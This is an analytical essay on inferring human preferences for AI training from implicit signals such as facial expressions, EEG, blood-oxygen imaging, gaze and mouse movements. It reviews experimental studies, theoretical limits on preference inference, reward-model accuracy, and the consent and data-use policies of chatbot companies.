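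In nine of ten live sessions, the taxi did better than it would have by driving at random, which is a low standard. In seven, the system ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best driving. The network also transferred to videos of a robot sorting rubbish, where its scores for eight attempts had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true results. Six of the researchers also tried to rank the objects from viewers' faces, with the objects disguised, and only one clearly beat chance.

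Cui and colleagues knew what their viewers wanted because they paid them, but a developer with a webcam feed doesn't have that information. The researchers point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and warn that people who know a system is reading their faces may put on expressions to steer it.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but only about 30% of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. The link between expressions and emotions also varies with culture and situation.

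Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts annoy the student. She scowls at 3 of those, and also at 9 of the other 90 because she is concentrating. A system that treats every scowl as a sign of annoyance would be wrong about 9 of the 12 scowls and would miss 7 of the 10 annoying drafts. Even a system that detected scowls perfectly would make these mistakes, because she can scowl without being annoyed and be annoyed without scowling. Knowing that she is annoyed would still not establish what she prefers, since she might be annoyed by criticism that she wants to keep receiving.

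### Error signals in the brain

When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, an EEG recording of their brain's electrical activity tends to show a characteristic dip within a fraction of a second. Researchers call this an error-related potential. It is small compared with the background noise, so a trained decoder estimates how likely a given stretch of EEG is to contain one.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, had people watch a program play simple games at one move every 1.5 seconds, while a decoder used their EEG to detect when they saw an error. Participants watched up to 20 games before training. The system learned from their decoded reactions which moves people considered good, and added this as an extra reward that faded as training went on. The most direct alternative, subtracting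 points whenever the decoder detects an error, would require someone to watch the whole of training. With the extra reward, the program learned about 2.25 times as fast as it did from winning and losing alone. In the maze game, the decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another, though less well.

Later work moved from games to robots. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. For each moment, the reward from the brain was

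$$r = 1 - p(\text{error})$$

where $p(\text{error})$ is the decoder's estimate. The system combined this with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions. By late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with the ordinary rewards alone, and succeeded 54% of the time when the researchers also rewarded it for following a good path.

The EEG came from an older dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so it can't reflect what they thought of this arm's movements. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from feedback about as noisy as decoded EEG. That is useful to know but much narrower than what the paper presents, which is a way for robots to learn unspoken preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles. In a thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned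 Robot Control*, Kim (2025) also tested three weights for the brain signal, and the heaviest worked best.

### Blood oxygen

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active parts of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow lags behind brain activity by several seconds.

For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The researchers sometimes made the automatic players fail on purpose, and trained decoders to tell good performance from bad. When the decoders had been trained on other recordings of the same people, their average F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With three levels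 of performance, it was 0.46, compared with 0.33 for guessing. On new people, the two-level scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, and calibrating with a fifth of the new person's data raised them only to between 0.52 and 0.57. Some participants said that watching the games was boring, which may have weakened the signal.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 of these people to help train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. A robot that learns by reinforcement keeps estimates, called Q-values, of the total reward each action will eventually lead to. Using the decoded brain signal to adjust the Q-values made the robot learn faster, but using it to adjust the immediate reward had no effect. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output,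 so the signal probably contributed to them.

The decoder may not have detected the participants' opinions, however, because in both studies the correct answers came from a program that calculated how good each action was. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels "are not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment." A developer would want to decode blood flow for tasks where no program can calculate the answer, such as writing a kind email, but labels for those tasks usually come from the person's own ratings.

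### Decoding satisfaction with AI-generated images

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, trained a decoder on such ratings. Ten healthy participants, with an average age of 21.5, wore a 64-channel EEG cap for 130 trials each. A trial went as follows:

1. The participant read a prompt for five seconds, then saw it for three seconds with an image that an AI model had made from it.
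2. The participant pressed a button to rate the image "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and then rated it a second time. The researchers dropped trials in which the two ratings differed.
3. The researchers kept two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press so that the signal would reflect the judgment and not the finger movement.

The study used at most 50 trials of each kind per person. The best decoder, which other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, matched the ratings 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the electrodes at the front of the head reduced this to 75.9%, the largest drop for any region. Accuracy peaked between one and two seconds before the press, which supports the claim that the decoder wasn't just detecting the movement.

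Everyday accuracy would probably be lower, because dropping inconsistent trials removed the images people were unsure about, where extra evidence would be most useful. The even split between liked and disliked images also makes the decoder look more reliable than it would be for a user who likes most images. If she likes 90 of every 100 and the decoder is 80.7% accurate on both kinds, it will label as disliked about 8 of the 10 she dislikes and 17 of the 90 she likes, so about two-thirds of those labels would be wrong.

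Zhang and colleagues then connected the decoder to image generators. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, a second AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again, up to five times. The share of images that people rated satisfactory rose for all seven generators, including from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o. But the study compared only first and final images, with no version that rewrote every prompt, rewrote at random, or let the user press a button. The brain signal indicated only that something was wrong, so the second model had to work out what. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the rewriting, and a button would have signalled dissatisfaction more accurately.

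### Decoders trained on self-reports

The 80.7% score measures how often the decoder agreed with the ratings. If a participant rated an image satisfactory out of politeness but her brain activity reflected her real opinion, a decoder that detected this would have scored lower.

The experiment's 80.7% agreement between decoder and ratings doesn't establish how often the decoder matches what people would endorse on reflection. Suppose the ratings match what people would endorse 85% of the time. If the decoder disagrees with every wrong rating, it is right 96% of the time, which is more accurate than asking people. If it repeats every wrong rating and adds its own mistakes, it is right only 66% of the time. If its disagreements are unrelated to whether the rating was wrong, it is right 71% of the time.

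The decoder also learns any consistent errors in the ratings it is trained on. If people regularly rate flattering drafts too highly, it learns to treat the brain's response to flattery as a sign of satisfaction, and adding more recordings does not correct this. Training can average out random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, so the decoder might become more accurate than any single rating. To show that it is more accurate than the ratings it learned from, a developer needs to compare both with some other outcome.

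Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains value options, supplies several such outcomes. Much of this research uses fMRI, which measures blood oxygen throughout the brain but requires people to lie still in a large scanner. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) scanned people while they looked at pictures of snacks. Participants later chose between snacks, and models based on the scans predicted their choices better than chance, even for new snacks and new groups of people. Brain activity can therefore contain information about choices people have not yet made. But this is evidence of predictive fidelity, and a dieter's scan might correctly predict that he will take chocolate he wishes he could refuse.

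Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) used brain data to get honest answers in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*. If flatmates split the cost of a faster internet connection according to how much each says it is worth, everyone has a reason to understate its value. The researchers assigned each participant a high or low value for a shared good, so they knew the true values. A decoder then predicted each participant's value from a brain scan with about 60% accuracy, and each person's payment depended on both their report and the prediction.

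A simplified version shows why such a weak decoder is enough. Suppose the decoder is right 60% of the time, and people pay $30 if it disagrees with their report. An honest person expects to lose $12 (40% of $30), and a liar expects to lose $18 (60%). Lying costs $6 more, so it isn't worthwhile if it would save only $5. The group can refund $12 to everyone without changing this difference. Under Krajbich and colleagues' rules, participants told the truth almost all the time. The scan gave people a reason to answer the question honestly rather than replacing the question. This works because people can't easily control the signal, which is also much of why it is intrusive.

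Brain activity has also sometimes predicted outcomes better than behaviour. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, forecast which projects would be funded online weeks later, but the participants' own decisions did not. Similarly, Berns and Moore (2012) found that activity in the same region was related to songs' later sales, while teenagers' ratings of the songs were not.

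Unlike the image study, these studies pass the test, because funding and sales are independent of what the participants said. However, the scans were better at forecasting the behaviour of strangers. A participant who declined to fund a film presumably didn't want to fund it, whether or not other people later did. A company could use scans of a few volunteers to guess what will sell, but that is no reason to think it would understand the student better by scanning her than by asking her. Sales also have the same weakness as engagement, because people buy things they later regret. None of these studies checked a decoder against what participants thought weeks later, which would come closer to testing evaluative fidelity.

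### Surprise, attention and arousal

Many bodily signals follow something related to preference without being preference. The student's reactions to a draft could mislead a developer in several ways:

| Signal | What it largely follows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Attention | She stares at an embarrassing mistake |
| Error-related potential | Surprise at an apparent error | She expects a bad draft and gets one, so the signal is weak |
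| Pulse, sweating, pupil size | Arousal | A joke and an insult have the same effect |
| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Mental effort, among other things | A difficult draft looks like a bad one, or the reverse |

In most of these experiments, an error such as a wrong move in a maze is both surprising and unwelcome, so a decoder could learn to detect either reaction. Xu and colleagues found that their decoder recognised 77% of errors in which the player moved to a wrong square, compared with 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. They suggest that some errors matter more to people, but the difference could also be because movement is easier to notice.

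The image study has a similar problem, because many of its prompts had requirements that anyone could check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins. A participant who counted six ice cubes would be dissatisfied, but the EEG might be recording that she had noticed the mismatch rather than her dissatisfaction. That would still help to catch mistakes, but not to learn whether she prefers watercolours to photographs. To separate the two, researchers would need images that all match the prompt and differ only in style, along with some pleasant surprises and some expected disappointments.

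### The best cases for measuring the body

Zhang and colleagues propose their system for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles. A brain signal could give these people more control over what others learn about their preferences, because it lets them object.

However, no one with such a condition took part in the study, and the method depends on abilities they may lack. The button press determined which two seconds of EEG the researchers analysed, so a system for paralysed users would need another way to find the right moment. Decoders also tend to need examples from the person who will use them. Zhang and colleagues say that performance without such calibration is still limited, and the fNIRS decoders performed close to chance on new people. So the people with the most to gain may find it hardest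 to supply the ratings the decoder learns from. Error-related potentials look more promising, because Kim and colleagues' decoder in the robot-arm study was typically 70% to 90% accurate on people it had not trained on.

Many people with ALS can still move their eyes and type by looking at letters on a screen. This uses an eye tracker too, but the person decides what to say with it. Decoding satisfaction from the brain makes most sense for someone who can no longer communicate even this way. That person also can't take the cap off, so someone else has to notice if they want to stop.

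Brain signals could also help when events happen too fast for people to report their reactions. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press one key for each right move in a maze and another for each wrong one. After the researchers excluded sessions with too few responses, the results were:

| Time between moves | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
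| 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| 1.0 seconds | 70% | 53% |
| 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |

At 1.5 seconds, the brain decoder was about as good as the workers on right moves and much better on wrong ones. But the workers were different people from the EEG volunteers, and were probably less attentive than people in a laboratory. Xu and colleagues also didn't test EEG at the faster speeds, where it would have had the biggest advantage. The case for EEG is plausible for someone supervising a fast-moving robot, but it hardly applies to the student, who can take all evening to decide what she thinks of a draft.

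Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a different case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One proposal is to train AI systems partly on brain recordings so that they represent the world more as people do, which might make their behaviour in unfamiliar situations more sensible. Another is to use recordings to infer what objectives the brain is pursuing. Both proposals aim to learn about brains in general, so the recordings could come from research volunteers and a company wouldn't need to monitor its users. Developers would still have to decide which objectives to serve, since a dieter's brain produces both the craving for chocolate and the wish to be rid of that craving.

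## Does a more intimate signal produce a better-aligned system?

The case for learning from people's eyes, faces and screens rests on four premises:

1. Intimate signals add information about what a person wants.
2. A learner can separate the person's preferences from their mistakes.
3. People behave the same way when someone is measuring them.
4. A system that predicts people's preferences better will serve them better.

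If all four hold, recording more of the student will produce a system that serves her better. If one fails badly for some task, the extra recording may not help, or may even make the system worse.

### Premise 1: intimate signals add information

Extra information shouldn't make decisions worse, because anyone who doesn't trust it can ignore it. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) makes this idea precise. Suppose a developer could turn dataset B into dataset A by adding noise or deleting parts of it, without knowing what the person really wants. Then an ideal decision-maker will do at least as well on average with B as with A, whatever the decision. A log of clicks and frowns is therefore at least as good as a log of clicks alone, since the developer could delete the frowns.

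This guarantee covers adding a signal but not replacing one. Adding noise to a gaze recording won't turn it into a survey answer, or the reverse, so a company can't use the theorem to decide whether to replace its survey with eye tracking. The theorem also defines success by the decision-maker's goals, which may not be the student's.

An ideal decision-maker knows how each signal relates to the truth and always chooses the best action given the evidence. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, show what happens when someone follows a worse rule. They split the expected loss into two parts:

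$$\text{expected loss} = \text{loss of an ideal user of the data} + \text{extra loss from using the data badly}$$

Extra data can raise only the second part. In the example from the first section, one click pointed to the student's preferred length with 73% reliability and one frown with 55%. When they conflict, an ideal decision-maker follows the click, because it would take six frowns to outweigh it, so the decision is still right 73% of the time. But if the developer wrongly believes that frowns are 90% reliable, the system follows the frown in every conflict and is right only 55% of the time. The ideal loss is still 27%, but misusing the frown adds 18 percentage points.

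Being able to ignore a signal also matters. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers decision-makers who are unsure of the probabilities and guard against the worst case. Free information never harms them if they can ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it. A company that automatically feeds camera data into training runs this risk unless someone checks whether the data helps and can stop using it.

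In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested how much information such signals add for chatbots. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 crowd workers. In each task, a worker picked a Wikipedia topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks, the worker saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which was better. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

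The researchers turned these recordings into features such as how far a worker read and how long they spent on each answer. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, then predicted which answer the worker preferred. Workers tended to read further into answers they liked.

| Information used | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Gaze | 61% |
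| Mouse | 63% |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% |

Preferences were hard to predict from the text because the chatbots rarely made obvious errors. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no examples to learn from, got only 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The higher figures are probably inflated. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. When they used every feature instead, the forest scored 61%. They also used a language model for the text and a forest for the recordings, so the gain doesn't come from the recordings alone. When they gave the selected features to the language model, it scored 59%. Some features also covered the time when workers were entering their ratings, so the mouse movements they recorded may sometimes have been workers selecting their answers.

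Even so, gaze and mouse data probably both contain some information that the text lacks. Gaze, which is recorded by camera, is the more intimate signal, but it added less. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, while adding mouse data to gaze raised it by about three. Mouse data was most useful for long answers, which workers had to scroll through, and gaze was most useful for short ones.

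### Premise 2: a learner can separate preferences from mistakes

Suppose the student starts every essay the night before it is due. She may enjoy the rush, or she may want to start early but keep failing to do so. A recording of her evenings would fit both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is much more general. They model a person as two parts. The reward function $R$ scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner $p$, which includes all of the person's habits, biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

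Now imagine a reversed planner, $-p$, which treats every reward function the way $p$ would treat its opposite. Reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ is perfectly rational, then $-p$ is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the least preferred option. In every situation, a rational student who wants short drafts behaves exactly like an anti-rational student who wants long ones, so watching her for longer can't show which she is. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

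The same ambiguity affects the formula that Jeon and colleagues proposed for combining clicks, frowns and ratings, because the probability of a choice depends only on β multiplied by the score. Scores of 3 and 2 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as scores of −3 and −2 with β = −1. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people choose what they want more often than not. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, but developers can't infer it from the log of choices.

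Instead of having reversed preferences, the student might want nothing and simply act as she does, or she might want only to do exactly what she does at each moment. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Without some assumption about how rational she is, whatever a system does for her could be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could do.

One might hope to rule out such explanations because they seem contrived. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation in which the student wants nothing is among the simplest of all. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has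 to describe her biases in detail. (They argue for this last point but don't prove it.)

#### Would data from the body help?

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example that suggests how a more intimate signal could produce a better-aligned system. Alice holds a strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Either of two motives could lead her to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

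If we could look inside Alice's decision-making, we might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, and so learn what she wanted. Bodily data can therefore provide evidence that a record of choices lacks. But we would first have to know which part of the process represented the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain the way a programmer might label the parts of a computer program.

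A decoder trained on a person's own ratings inherits the errors in those ratings, and one trained on behaviour has a similar weakness. *NeuRL* (2022), for example, infers a subject's reward function from behaviour, then learns to predict that reward from neural activity. If the inferred reward function were backwards, the decoder would fit the recordings just as well but would label satisfaction as dissatisfaction.

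#### Replies to the impossibility result

The problem is much smaller for perfectly rational agents. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who can choose the situations such an agent faces needs only a few to learn its reward function, except for the function's scale and zero point. This doesn't help with people, because we don't know how rational they are.

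Another reply is that mistakes can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a learner with a correct model of how people err can learn more from their behaviour than it could if they were rational. For example, if the student locks her phone in a drawer before she starts writing, a learner that models temptation could infer that the phone distracts her and that she would rather work. But the paper also finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can be worse than not learning from their behaviour at all.

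The most practical reply is that nobody needs to take anti-rational students seriously. We judge what other people want all the time, and our judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and argue that we can do it because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and developers can build them into a system.

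The conclusions then depend on how good the assumptions are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every realistic model of human behaviour to be at least slightly wrong, so they ask how much a small error can distort the inferred preferences. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors, though better models reduced them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed because many different preferences fit the same behaviour.

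The student could resolve much of the ambiguity about her essays by saying, "I hate leaving them to the last minute." An anti-rational student would say the opposite of what she means, so the developer still has to assume that she is mostly honest and understands her own preferences. That assumption is easier to accept than a detailed theory of what her frowns mean, and she can correct the system if it misunderstands her. Her answer could still be unreliable, since Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

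This premise is most likely to hold when a person's preferences are hardly in doubt, as when someone watches a robot arm hit an obstacle, and least likely when people often act against their own wishes.

### Premise 3: people behave the same way when someone is measuring them

Many people know that apps learn from their behaviour, and some change what they do to influence what they see. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some clicked on posts to get more like them, or quickly skipped posts to get fewer. A user who was tired of a repetitive feed might skip videos they would normally enjoy.

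Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback". The skip is behaviour, but it resembles a rating because the user means it as a message, much like pressing Xiaohongshu's "Not interested" option. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show that a developer can't assume a skip means dislike, since it may be a request for variety.

This kind of reaction doesn't always make a signal worse. If the app can recognise which skips are deliberate, it learns what the user wants the feed to become, which might be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. But deliberate and ordinary skips look the same in the log.

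Blackwell's guarantee also assumes that what the decision-maker observes doesn't react to being observed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that a player can be worse off with more information when other players adjust to it. For example, if the student knows that an assistant records all her drafts, she may stop writing the rough, honest ones it would have learned the most from.

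Some evidence suggests that people censor themselves in this way under government surveillance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so other events could explain part of the change. People may also be less afraid of a chatbot company than of a government.

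Avoidance is harder for a developer to deal with than pretence. The developer might notice a user's odd skips, but can't see a question that the user decided not to type. Measuring the user's body doesn't solve this, because although a brain signal is harder to fake than a click, the user could avoid an embarrassing subject just as easily.

People may also get used to being recorded, as some participants did in the screenshot study by Shaikh and colleagues. Their behaviour may well have become more natural, but people can't hold something back from a recorder they have forgotten. Recording people secretly would also prevent them from reacting, because they wouldn't know they were being recorded. So the easiest ways to make this premise true also make the measurement more intrusive.

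### Premise 4: better prediction produces a better system

Chang and colleagues also tested whether their predictions led to better chatbots. They used each predictor to label which answer was better in the side-by-side comparisons, and trained eight small language models on those labels with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training.

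| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% (by definition) | 0.11 |
| Text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, reducing their gain from 0.35 to 0.19. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is only about two standard errors and could be due to chance. Either way, the result is no evidence that the camera helped. Chang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had learned accidental patterns in the noisy gaze data. The gains with and without gaze were almost the same for short answers, but for long answers the gain was 0.43 with the mouse alone and 0.23 with both.

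Even more surprisingly, the first row shows that training directly on the workers' choices helped less than training on guesses from the mouse data, although those choices were what every predictor was meant to predict and more than a third of the guesses were wrong. One likely reason is that the predictors gave a confidence score for each label, and the training put more weight on confident labels. The workers' choices had no confidence scores, so Chang and colleagues had to use a different version of DPO for them. If this explains the result, a developer might get much of the benefit by asking workers how sure they were.

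The experiment has several other limitations. Webcams measure gaze poorly, and a better eye tracker might have changed the result. The trained models had about 1 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. The mouse labels beat the text labels for six of the eight models but did worse for the other two.

An AI judged most of the answers, and a small check with human raters makes its scores look less reliable. On 30 questions put to one of the models, the raters scored the answers 0.38 points higher after training with gaze and mouse labels, and lower after training with text labels. On the same questions, the AI judge gave both the same gain. This is some evidence in favour of recording people, but the raters didn't assess the version trained with mouse labels alone, so we can't tell whether gaze contributed.

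#### Why accuracy can mislead

Other research helps explain how a more accurate predictor could train a worse system. Accuracy depends only on whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one reward model gives three answers scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the first gives reinforcement learning almost no signal about which answers to make more likely.

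Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training slows down when the scores of a language model's likely answers have low variance. The minimum training time grows in proportion to

$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a chatbot more slowly than a much less accurate one. Developers usually rescale the scores, but this doesn't help if a reward model separates answers that the chatbot would rarely give and bunches together the ones it usually gives. Razin and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't directly explain what happened with DPO in the IFLLM experiment.

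Some errors are even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses a model that often produces mediocre answers and rarely excellent ones. If the reward model scores the mediocre answers accurately, training can get stuck on them for a long time, because they are better than average and the model keeps producing them. Scoring them too low pushes the model towards the excellent ones. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the model would almost never give. The paper introduces new accuracy measures that account for which errors do harm. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

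Accuracy can also hide a disastrous mistake. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on about 52,000 comparisons, which they generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
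|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it further back, toward the person, usually meant the robot was doing better. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon back instead of getting it close to the mouth. Both call for the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth. No example had shown the reward model that going further was wrong, and the trained robot kept moving the spoon back, sometimes behind the person's head.

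Irrelevant information made such mistakes more likely. In the reaching task, only the distance to the target and the effort of moving counted, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. The more of these measurements Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did. An ideal decision-maker would have ignored them, but a reward model trained on limited examples can treat a coincidence as a cause. Although these measurements described a robot rather than a person, a camera pointed at the student would also record many things unrelated to her preferences.

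Accuracy is a better guide when a system uses a reward model only to choose between finished answers. In a method called best-of-N, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' scores on an accuracy test strongly predicted how well they did this. For reinforcement learning, the outcome also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. The difference may arise partly because training changes the language model and can push it towards unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. Choosing between a few ordinary answers carries less of this risk.

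All of these studies judge a system against some fixed standard of quality. If the signal is engagement, a system can predict it well, train smoothly and still waste people's time.

### Where the argument works

The argument is strongest for immediate reactions to clear events. Someone supervising a fast robot arm doesn't want it to hit things, so a brain signal that follows a collision is easy to interpret. The signal appears within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to fake it. And if the robot uses the signal only to stop, rather than to learn what the person wants in general, misreading it causes a brief pause instead of a lasting error in the robot's behavior.

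Mouse movements have some promise for long chatbot answers, where they reveal how far people read, but a developer would still have to repeat the IFLLM experiment with larger models and human judges. The right test for a camera is to train the same chatbot with and without camera data and ask people which version they prefer, because a gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the chatbot has improved.

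People may avoid the system or change what they say when a subject is sensitive, and a more intimate recording could make this worse. When people act against their own wishes, for example by leaving essays to the last minute, scrolling endlessly or seeking flattery, the developer needs to know which behaviour they regret. A camera might detect a student's frustration as she writes an essay at midnight, but she might be frustrated with the essay, with the chatbot or with herself for starting so late.

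## What valid consent to preference measurement requires

A developer should usually get a person's agreement before collecting a more intimate signal, even when the signal would help. Agreement counts as valid consent when it is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. Suppose a company offers the student a writing assistant that learns from her webcam. Her consent is informed if she knows what the camera records, what the company can work out from it and who will see the results. It is voluntary if she can refuse without losing something she needs. It is specific if she agrees to a particular use, such as improving her drafts, rather than to anything the company thinks of later. It is revocable if she can change her mind and the company then stops.

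These conditions are familiar from medical and research ethics, and European law uses similar ones. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The kinds of signal meet the first three conditions to different degrees:

| Signal | Informed? | Voluntary? | Specific? |
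|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Usually | Usually, question by question | Yes, if the company says how it will use the answers |
| Ratings | About the click, but often not about what it shares | Usually | Not if one click shares a whole conversation |
| Clicks and edits | Often not, when collection is on by default | Only if the user can opt out and keep using the product | Rarely |
| Passive monitoring | About the recorder, but not about what it will capture | Depends on who is asking | No, because it records whatever happens |
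| Physiological signals | About the sensor, but not about all it may reveal | Depends on who is asking | No, because the person can't choose which reactions to share |

Revocability varies less across these signals. A person can usually stop the collection of any of them, but it is much harder to undo what a model has already learned from them.

### What a thumbs-up permits after an opt-out

A user who has turned off training has already refused once. Even so, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release a whole conversation to OpenAI or Anthropic, as earlier examples showed, and Google's rule can reach into other conversations too:

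| Company | What it may use when the user sends feedback |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation |
| Google | The feedback and its context, including the last 24 hours of chats with any uploads and connected-app data in them, which it keeps for up to three years |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and the privacy pages for Google's Gemini chatbot state that this applies to people who have opted out. Anthropic's policy on ratings makes no exception for them.

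This rule is defensible because pressing the button is a deliberate act, and a company can't learn much from a thumbs-up without seeing the answer it refers to. But someone who rates a recipe probably doesn't expect Google to also collect last night's chat about a medical test. On Anthropic's business accounts, which it doesn't train on by default, an employee's thumbs-up can release a conversation about the employer's affairs unless the account's owner has disabled the button.

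Turning off training also doesn't stop every use of a person's data. OpenAI may still train on what people do in its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity. Its coding tool Codex has a separate setting for sharing the user's wider working environment. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety filters flag. These uses may be justified, but a student who turns off one setting and believes she has refused them all is not well informed. OpenAI turns sharing on by default for personal accounts, and many users have never changed the setting. The GDPR doesn't count silence as consent, although a company can sometimes use data on other legal grounds.

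### Why consent gets harder as signals become more intimate

A student answering a survey can skip a question about her family, but she can't withhold her reaction if a chatbot mentions her family while she is wearing an EEG cap. She can only refuse the whole recording or take the cap off partway through, and taking it off then may reveal that the topic upset her. If she consents to the recording of an involuntary signal, she therefore consents to reveal her reactions to anything that comes up, including those she would have kept private if asked.

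Researchers also cannot list in advance everything a recording may later reveal. People who liked pages on Facebook could hardly have expected researchers to infer their personalities from this. Brain recordings have the same problem, because decoders keep improving and old recordings remain useful. For instance, the EEG used to train a simulated robot arm came from people who had watched a different robot years earlier. Those volunteers may have agreed to later research in general terms, but nobody could have told them everything that later decoders would be used to detect.

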